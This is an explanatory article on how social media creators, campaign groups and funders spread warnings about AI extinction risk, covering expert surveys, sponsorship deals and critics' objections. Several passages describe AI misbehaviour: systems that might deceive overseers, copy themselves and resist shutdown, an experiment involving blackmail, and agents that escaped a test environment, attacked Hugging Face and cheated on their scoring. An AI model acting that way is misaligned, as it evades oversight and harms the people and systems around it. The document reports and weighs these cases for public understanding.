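# Social media influencers and warnings of AI catastrophe: how concern about superintelligence reaches general audiences

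## The warning, the people who spread it and the kinds of evidence

Some AI researchers, campaigners and online video makers publicly warn that future artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Critics call these messages doom messaging, while a more neutral term is catastrophe warnings. Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They describe an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity.

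For years the warnings circulated mainly within the AI safety movement, the researchers, charities and donors who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Since 2025 the warnings have reached much larger audiences, in good part through creators, commonly called influencers. Creators are people with a personal following on a video, podcast or social platform, whether or not anyone pays them for a given post.

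### The claim, step by step

Building a better AI system involves writing code, designing experiments and reading the results, and AI systems already do part of this work. If they came to do nearly all of it, each system could help build a more capable successor, which would be better at building the next one, and progress would no longer depend on how fast human researchers think. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and its runaway form an intelligence explosion. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the writer Vernor Vinge in 1993. The paper also describes existing software, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, that proposes and tests changes to itself, but cautions that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

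Researchers disagree about how close AI is to improving itself by automating AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory staff. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 26% thought AI could already improve itself in this way and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Both samples are too small to show reliably what share of the field holds each view.

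Faster progress would do no harm in itself if people could still control the result. Today they do this by checking a system's work and correcting it or switching it off when it misbehaves, which requires understanding what it is doing. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people fear that a sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist a shutdown. People might also give up control gradually and voluntarily. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with society-wide risks from AI, describes people delegating more and more decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and handing over power with them.

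The argument that a system beyond human control would harm people does not assume malice. Developers train a modern AI system's neural network until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot simply read off what it will pursue in new conditions. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasise this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their case as a warning that the goals developers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. The argument also draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. A superintelligence could then treat people as rivals for those resources, or as the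 ones who might switch it off.

People who make this argument can now point to a small-scale case. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an investigation that found about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to cheat on it. The agents pursued a test score in ways their developers had not intended, which supports the point about goals but doesn't show whether much more capable systems would be impossible to stop.

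"Doom" also covers people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, as Axios notes. The AI needs no goals of its own in those scenarios, so a listener can find doom plausible while rejecting every step above.

### How far experts disagree

People in the field state their overall view as a p(doom), a personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Estimates span nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times reports that he also said nobody knows how to estimate it. Anthropic's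 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but that need not mean extinction.

A survey represents the field's views better than a list of famous names. AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. They gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

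The median had been 5% a year earlier, so it doubled, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. The mean rose only about two points, from 16.2% in 2023, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The spread of answers matters more. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25% for a December 2024 survey with the same median, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

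Even these numbers may be unreliable. Only one in ten researchers replied, and those who were worried may have answered more readily than those who weren't. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the previous round of the survey framed its extinction question. The survey's lead researcher replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Even with a better method, though, the answers would still be opinions about something that has never happened rather than measured frequencies.

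A high estimate also doesn't determine what should be done. AI Impacts asked its respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

Headlines often put these figures beside other "10%" figures that measure different things. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. Their definition of catastrophe included losses above 100 billion US dollars, which is far less severe than extinction. IDM also cites an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century.

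To examine the reasons for the disagreement, Field surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation. Members of the "tool" group also knew less of the safety literature. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

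Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The data fit the reverse explanation just as well, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. When Field had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about the dangers of technology, their views hardly changed, which weakens the idea that missing information explains the divide. Still, 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought others overstate those risks.

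Viewers who ask a chatbot for a second opinion may get a false impression of agreement. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published expert polls.

### Who carries the warning

Specialist explainers make AI risk their main subject. Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, has for years turned AI safety research into short lessons, first as a guest on the channel Computerphile and then on his own. His viewers mostly come because they are already interested in the topic.

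A general science creator can bring AI risk to people who came for other topics. Hank Green, an author and YouTuber with a large following, made a paid post on AI risk for his science channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* quotes him as leaning towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other positions seriously. His case shows that a creator can publish a warning without being convinced by it.

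Campaign groups use communication to pursue policy outcomes. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, publishes its own videos and sponsors videos by creators, including Green. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public".

Some testimony comes from current and former staff of the companies that build the technology. The best-known example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public accusation against his employers. The nonprofit Palisade Research has since published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In his interview, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. SMARTmania reports that Palisade admits the sample is not representative, because it approached people through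 its own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

People also move between these roles. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022, founded Palisade, and now appears in viral videos and trains creators to talk about extinction.

### From one sentence to paid videos

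In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement was persuasive because of who signed it, and it did not explain how extinction would happen.

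In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, released "AI 2027", a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book that September. The two works gave creators a plot, dates and a blunt title, which were much easier to make content from than a sentence signed by executives.

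Campaigners changed their methods at about the same time. Over the previous decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2025 and 2026, several groups began to pay or train creators instead. Creators can bring these groups a much larger audience, as ControlAI found. When the newspaper reported on the group, the videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total over two years, while a single paid collaboration had drawn 1.6 million.

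### Why creators matter as a channel

In a summer 2024 survey, the Pew Research Center found that 21% of US adults, and 37% of those under 30, regularly got news from news influencers on social media. These figures cover news in general, and viewers might not count Green's science videos or a comedian's podcast as news.

Older research also gives reason to expect creators to matter. Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues studied how voters in an Ohio county made up their minds in the 1940 presidential election. Voters mentioned conversations with other people more often than radio or newspapers, which the researchers had expected to sway people directly. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this finding into the theory of the two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, who follow a subject closely, and from them to everyone else.

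Creators similarly read the papers and put them into everyday language, which is much of their work. Ladish told a room of creators that ordinary people do not talk about "recursive self-improvement" and that such terms mean nothing to them. Janet Oganah, who posts about AI and jobs on TikTok, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She says they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

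Lazarsfeld's theory fits creators imperfectly, because his opinion leaders were friends, relatives and workmates, who could answer back and whom people had reason to trust. Creators speak to strangers, and a sponsor may have paid for the message. The theory makes it plausible that creators influence their audiences, but it doesn't show how much.

### Four questions that need different evidence

People arguing about whether the warnings "work" tend to treat four questions as one: whether audiences saw a message, whether they believed it, whether the issue became a priority for them, and whether they did anything.

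Platform data are only a rough guide to the first of these. Each platform has its own rule for counting views, but all of them count the times a post or video was shown or started, rather than the number of people who saw it. Packaging can also greatly change the view count. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one of his videos about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It went on to reach 10 million views.

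An opinion poll can measure how many people think AI might cause extinction, but it cannot show that a video gave them the idea. To show that, a researcher has to randomly assign some people to watch the warning and others to watch something else. Surveying an audience is a poor substitute because its members chose to watch or attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on AI risk put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

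People can believe a warning and still worry more about other things, such as rent. Researchers call an issue's rank among people's concerns its salience, and polls measure it best when respondents have to choose between problems. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Among experts, too, half of the AI Impacts respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

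Action is the hardest to establish. Tests that compare messages can record whether people sign a petition or contact a politician, but many only ask whether people would, and saying yes is easier than acting. Case reports describe what particular people did after a particular post, sometimes in great detail, but a single case is rarely enough to show what they would have done without the post.

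## Records of funding: grants, fellowships and sponsored videos

A sponsored warning about AI usually starts with a wealthy donor who gives money to a nonprofit. The nonprofit pays, trains or employs a creator, who makes the post. Grant records, application pages and the groups' own reports document most of these steps, though rarely all of them for the same video.

The entry *Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* in Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists $289,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, through the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CAIS, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, has been building a team to attract public attention. Its job advertisement *Head of Video* calls public awareness "the single biggest bottleneck in AI safety". The grant entry doesn't tie Tallinn's money to any project, so it doesn't show whether the money funded a particular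 video.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube channel Doom Debates, asks his viewers for donations, as in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026). Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a crowdfunding site, sponsors the show so that donations are tax-deductible. The writer Leighton Woodhouse says at the start of *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* that he works for the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, and that his job is to make YouTube videos.

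Donors were paying for videos well before the recent wave. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* records a two-year, €2.4 million contract with Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel and design studio. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It later agreed to pay another €2.7 million for short videos on platforms such as TikTok, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*. The brief was much wider than AI, covering humanity's long-run future and topics relevant to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

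### Training creators: the Frame Fellowship

The Frame Fellowship trains people who already make content. Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started it after Singh ran creator campaigns for AI safety groups and found too few people able to do the work. Singh reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the first cohort ran from January to March 2026, with 11 fellows out of more than 150 applicants.

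The organisers offered fellows flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources, according to *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website. At least one accepted fellow still appealed for donations on Manifund to cover travel, accommodation and basic living costs. In return for this support, fellows had to devote 60% of their content during the eight weeks to AI's impact on society and could choose the rest freely, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026. Videos about automation at work counted towards the 60%, as did videos about catastrophe.

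Singh counts more than 260 pieces of content from the first cohort. About 60% of the fellows then received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups that included the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. ControlAI was also a partner of the fellowship. Fellows who hoped for paid work afterwards therefore had some reason to please the groups that might offer it, even though no rule required fellows to reach particular conclusions.

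The second cohort works more closely with those groups. *Meet the Fellows* introduces 14 people, including a former CNBC correspondent and a director with major advertising awards, for a ten-week programme from 7 September to 15 November 2026. One fellow is turning CAIS's research into content for a general audience, and another is building a video journalism project with the Midas Project. Singh had invited AI safety organisations to take fellows who would "amplify your messages". Fellows in these placements are closer to press officers than to independent YouTubers. Others have kept their own projects, such as a channel that will investigate AI-enabled fraud and synthetic media.

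Mox, a San Francisco venue that helps to present Frame, also planned a paid three-month fellowship for twenty people. It pitched the fellowship as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", because a dollar spent on video buys a lot of viewing time. A Berkeley residency called Plz Don't Kill Us had a much narrower requirement than Frame. Up to 100 creators would get free housing and food in exchange for daily short videos about existential risk from AI, according to Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*.

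### Grants and sponsorships

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, funds creators' own channels. FLI's head of communications told The Washington Post that its digital media accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, not actual spending. Even at that rate, the accelerator would need more than four years to match what Open Philanthropy committed to Kurzgesagt in two contracts.

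The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funds creators through its *Digital Media Accelerator*. It asks for people who already have a following and says it especially wants those who will make AI safety a regular part of their output. Its examples include a TikTok account with daily AI news, a podcast for general listeners and a short series on how advanced AI would affect work. In September 2026 FLI narrowed its priorities to the industry's "race-to-replace", harms and incidents from advanced systems, and the possibility of losing control of them. FLI also funds intermediaries. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) records a recommended grant of $250,000 to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

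ControlAI sponsors or co-produces individual videos as part of a lobbying campaign to prevent the development of superintelligence. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) counts 14 videos made with creators between December 2024 and January 2026, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total. The group also briefs lawmakers and runs online tools through which, by its own count, over 30,000 people have sent more than 160,000 messages to politicians in the United States and Britain. Miotti doesn't report how many of those people came from a creator's video.

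CAIS has reached creators through intermediaries. Before starting Frame, Singh ran a campaign with CAIS that used five creators. Singh (2025) then proposed a larger scheme in *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, which would distribute topics from partners including CAIS and ControlAI. The organisers intended to pay $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views after a week, $200 for up to 100,000 and $400 for more. Singh asked for $55,000 to pay about 100 creators. Six days before the appeal closed in December 2025, it had raised nothing, although ten creators had already posted more than 15 videos.

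### What sponsors control

Frame and FLI mostly influence the subject of a video. Singh's affiliate scheme had more influence over the content. Its staff turned technical papers into briefs, with talking points, visuals and a narrative hook for each audience, and reviewed each video before the creator published it. Singh described this review as a check on accuracy and promised that creators could decide how to present the material.

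ControlAI had a much bigger part in a video by Rational Animations, an animated explainer channel on YouTube. According to *RA x ControlAI video*, a post that accompanied the release, one of the channel's writers and Miotti adapted the script from The Compendium, an online text on the risk of extinction from AI, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds. The post describes this as a partnership and lists no payment. ControlAI therefore influenced the video's argument, main reference and wording. The video ended by asking viewers to support or join ControlAI.

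That ending bothered some readers of the post, including people who liked the video. One wrote that general advice on what to do would have aged better than an appeal for a single organisation. The commenter argued that viewers who had joined on the channel's recommendation would feel betrayed if ControlAI later campaigned in bad faith.

Readers also found mistakes that had survived the rounds of feedback. The script suggested that fundamental principles of computation allow a large enough AI model to do any intellectual task a human can. It illustrated this with the universal approximation theorem, which concerns neural networks' ability to approximate mathematical functions. Commenters pointed out that much simpler tools, such as polynomials, have the same property, and that the theorem doesn't establish how well a network will handle new cases after training. A member of the team later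 accepted most of this criticism and called it an honest mistake, though the script's main author still disagreed. The script also claimed that the founders of every top AI company had spoken out about extinction. When a reader asked about the Chinese company DeepSeek, the team conceded that it had written the line before DeepSeek became a leading laboratory. Both errors made the case for extinction risk look stronger than it was, and a sponsor who already believes the conclusion is probably not well placed to catch such errors.

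ControlAI's best-known sponsorship, an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow, may have softened the message. *Zebras all the way down*, a critical essay on fromjason.xyz, claims that Green read out the 2023 CAIS statement almost word for word but dropped "extinction". If so, viewers heard experts call for attention to a risk from AI without hearing how extreme a risk they meant. The essay treats the omission as suspicious, since the experts' authority was the reason to quote them. The channel could also have simply wanted to avoid alarming people. ControlAI uses the word in its own material, so it had no obvious reason to want it removed.

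The sponsorship also did not affect Green's other work. He pointed The Washington Post to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Much of the funded content is not about extinction, so a count of funded videos would greatly overstate the number of catastrophe warnings. Singh's first affiliate videos included ones about whether AI prefers Christians or atheists, how little a model from OpenAI's GPT series valued Donald Trump's life, and the causes of bias. Janet Oganah, one of the first Frame fellows, posts mainly about jobs. Other videos supported by AI safety groups explain how researchers measure progress or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. Funders may see these topics as a way to interest people in catastrophic risk later, and FLI's new priorities lean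 towards loss of control.

### The offer that Sabine Hossenfelder refused

In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, said she had refused such an offer in a video titled "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". Worrall (2026) shared the video under the same title on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, above a blurb about "murky motives" and "underhand tactics".

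Her title describes a payment for a conclusion. None of the terms set out above goes quite that far, since they specify a subject, a quota or a review, not a verdict on whether AI will kill people. In practice the difference can be small, because a sponsor who asks for a video on how humanity might lose control of AI, and offers to help with the script, doesn't need to add that the video should sound worried. A creator who thinks the danger unlikely could reasonably see this as an offer to say something she doesn't believe, though another could take the same money and keep his doubts, as Green did.

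### Disclosure rules

Rules on paid posts exist mainly to protect shoppers and are poorly suited to paid warnings about AI. The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Endorsement Guides explain how the law against deceptive commercial practices applies to creators. Someone who endorses a product must clearly disclose any "material connection" to the seller, meaning a link that the audience wouldn't expect and that could change how much weight they give the endorsement. Such links include payment and benefits such as free travel.

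A paid video that only warns about AI probably falls outside the guides. They define "product" broadly enough to include a company or a whole industry, but the claim that superintelligence might kill everyone isn't something a seller offers, and the FTC has little authority over genuine charities. Federal election law doesn't cover such a video either, because its disclaimer rules chiefly concern candidates and political committees rather than general issues.

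British rules put more weight on control. The industry-funded Advertising Standards Authority requires advertisements to be easily recognisable. It treats a creator's post as an advertisement if the sponsor paid for it, in money or in kind, and had some control over the content. Control can mean final approval or a demand for particular themes or messages. The advertising code can also cover campaigns by charities and cause groups. Consumer law, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, bans paid promotion presented as editorial content, whether or not the sponsor controlled it, but only when it promotes a product.

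Under the British test, a video that a campaign group paid for and helped to script would very likely need a label. A video funded by a grant that left the creator free to say anything probably wouldn't. A regulator could argue either way about a fellowship like Frame. Its free housing is a payment in kind, and its 60% quota is a demand about themes, but the fellows choose their own arguments and their sponsors don't approve each post.

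Platforms and funders have set their own disclosure rules. YouTube requires creators to declare paid sponsorships and shows viewers a notice when they do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires all successful applicants to its *Digital Media Accelerator* to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". An earlier version of the programme's page did not include this requirement, so FLI seems to have added it after the programme began. The wording leaves the method to the creator, who might mention the grant aloud or put it at the bottom of a description that few people open. Labels on single videos also don't show longer funding relationships. A former fellow who posts about AI a month after leaving a funded residency may have nothing to declare for that post, even though the residency may have prompted it.

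### Public information or manufactured concern

Foundations often pay for videos on subjects they think the public neglects. The Sloan Foundation's *Independent Media Initiative* (2025) records $521,400 for science video prizes and help in starting new channels. The closest parallel is in Carnegie Corporation's *Complexly* (2026), which describes a two-year grant to the company that produces SciShow for a series on nuclear risk, made because public understanding of nuclear dangers "remains low". AI safety groups give almost the same reason for their spending. They also publish their aims and many of their terms, which people running a covert influence campaign would avoid.

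The parallel is weaker for ControlAI than for FLI's more general grants. Carnegie presents its series as civic education, while ControlAI wants viewers to press politicians for a particular ban, so its sponsorships resemble campaign advertising more than science funding. The subjects also differ, because nobody doubts that nuclear weapons could kill millions of people, but experts disagree enormously about whether AI could cause extinction. A sponsored explainer that takes one side of that disagreement needs more scrutiny than one about a danger everyone accepts.

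Critics who suspect manufactured concern can point out that the same few organisations help to train creators, supply them with material and hire some of them afterwards. Someone who sees similar warnings on five channels may take them for five independent judgements, when a single campaign could have arranged them all. Singh's proposal favoured many small creators over one large channel, partly because audiences see small creators as "authentic and relatable". Companies use small influencers for the same reason. The creators may well mean what they say, but the method relies on audiences' trust in them rather than in the sponsor. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Washington Post that money flowing to the opposing AI camps has polarised the field and undermined policy at a time when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

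However, critics can't show that funders manufactured concern without evidence that the payments made people worry more. Budgets and contracts don't provide that evidence, because some of the creators would have covered AI anyway and their audiences would have heard news about AI from other sources.

A payment also doesn't show whether a creator believes the warning. Singh turned down a six-figure consulting job and moved to the Bay Area after reading "AI 2027", before there was any fellowship to pay for it. Frame looked for past involvement with AI safety, among other things, when it chose its second cohort. In such cases, funders are often paying people who already agree with them to say so more frequently and more skilfully. However, these accounts come from people with an interest in seeming sincere.

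The public records are also incomplete. Open Philanthropy noted in its second Kurzgesagt entry that it doesn't usually publish contractor agreements, which it used to pay for those videos. *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, a Manifund funding proposal from inside the movement, estimates what Open Philanthropy paid per Kurzgesagt view but states that its writers don't have the exact details of the sponsorship. Totals from public records are therefore likely to be too low. Refused offers leave no grant entry, so unless creators disclose them, as Hossenfelder did, the creators who appear in sponsored videos will look more united than the full group that sponsors approached.

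## Objections to the warnings and the paid case for optimism

Both sides of the dispute now pay creators, and Sabine Hossenfelder refused money from one of them. People who dismiss catastrophe warnings disagree among themselves. Some think the industry has oversold AI and that it is far too limited to threaten humanity's survival. Others think AI is powerful and will do enormous good, as long as governments don't overregulate it.

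### Too weak to fear, or too useful to slow down

The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the first view in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He describes the agents behind the summer's hacking incidents as ordinary programs that ask a language model for a next step, carry it out blindly and then ask again. He doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are patchier than company announcements suggest. But he still expects agents with hacking tools, no guardrails and days without supervision to do a lot of damage. He wants companies to stop building that kind, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue.

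David Sacks, an investor who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, takes the second. He wants American companies to build AI quickly under light rules, and he treats fear of it as a threat to growth and to the country's lead over China. He and Newport both reject the extinction story, but Newport is much closer to the campaigners than to Sacks on what companies should be allowed to do. Rapid progress in AI would undermine Newport's doubts about superintelligence, while Sacks could cite it as a reason to go faster.

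The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will eventually pass humans, and that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since 2019. Those repeated doubts are a good reason to discount his next prediction of a stall. They don't answer his point about experiments, since an AI much cleverer than any biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow.

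Pinker also responds to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer by saying "don't build one". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats this as part of a wider argument that people will be able to intervene at several checkpoints, when they decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give it weapons and whether to leave it switched on. Swoboda and his co-authors doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a system that could out-plan and manipulate people might not let them switch it off. They take the earliest checkpoint seriously, as do campaigners such as ControlAI, who want a law against building superintelligence, as Pinker's advice would imply.

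### "You need to be able to prove or disprove them"

Heidy Khlaaf was a safety engineer at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. She thinks the case for doom resembles a religious argument if it can't meet that standard.

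Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, makes the more practical objection that warnings tend to jump from a clever AI to a deadly virus. Laboratory work, he argues, depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and one error ruins it. According to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, Xing regards appeals to an incomprehensible superintelligence as hand-waving. He accepts such appeals in casual conversation but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone writes laws.

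The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to putting numbers on the risk. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two estimates. Nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 0.38%. Véliz leans towards the lower figures, but mainly concludes that people are clueless and that such predictions reveal little about the world. Part of the gap comes from the different dates and outcomes, but the rest is still too wide for anyone to rely on a particular number. This doesn't show that the risk is small, because not knowing the odds is as good a reason to distrust 0.38% as 30.5%.

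Andy Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, accepts Khlaaf's point but denies that it matters much. He argues that nobody can test nuclear deterrence theory or a forecast about war with China, yet governments use both. He also says the argument about AI breaks no known law of nature. I think he is right that untestable forecasts can be worth having, but governments have centuries of wars to reason from and no history of superintelligence.

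Daniel Kokotajlo's work offers a better reply. "AI 2027" puts dates on intermediate steps, such as how well agents will write code and how much they will speed up research, so people can test the early stages of the forecast long before they know whether AI will cause extinction. When he and a colleague graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast. The grading wasn't independent, and being roughly right about coding agents doesn't show that a later system would kill anyone.

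Sceptics have also checked the early stages of the argument. In November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi went through it step by step in *Humanity in the Age of AI* and reported no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no misalignment that resisted correction. If he could look for these things, the argument is at least partly testable.

His charts are weaker than his conclusion, though. One shows no sudden acceleration in progress, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a formula that assumes a smooth relationship, so it could hardly have shown a jump. Another shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But the best scores were close to the maximum by 2025, leaving little room for gains. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eight months after he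 wrote, and that at least complicates his claim about strategic awareness.

Some of those giving the warnings make Khlaaf's objection harder to answer. Nate Soares argues that the exact method of extinction doesn't matter, because a self-improving AI would find strategies that humans can't imagine. He may be right, but this means that refuting a particular scenario wouldn't refute his argument.

The Homeland Security News Wire article *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how physicists once settled a fear of extinction. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it.

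Nobody has equations for what a superintelligence would do, so researchers have to test the steps separately. They can measure whether AI research accelerates as AI does more of it, and whether models keep unintended goals after training meant to remove them. They can also examine single scenarios. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes a RAND report that concluded that safeguards around command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, and named changes that could alter this. Results like these should raise or lower people's estimates, though none could confirm the final step before it happened.

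### Fear as a sales pitch

Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype". Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the same case in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023). She argues that when a company frightens people about its product, it also tells investors and future employees how powerful the product is. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that apocalyptic scenarios help laboratories recruit certain kinds of people. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

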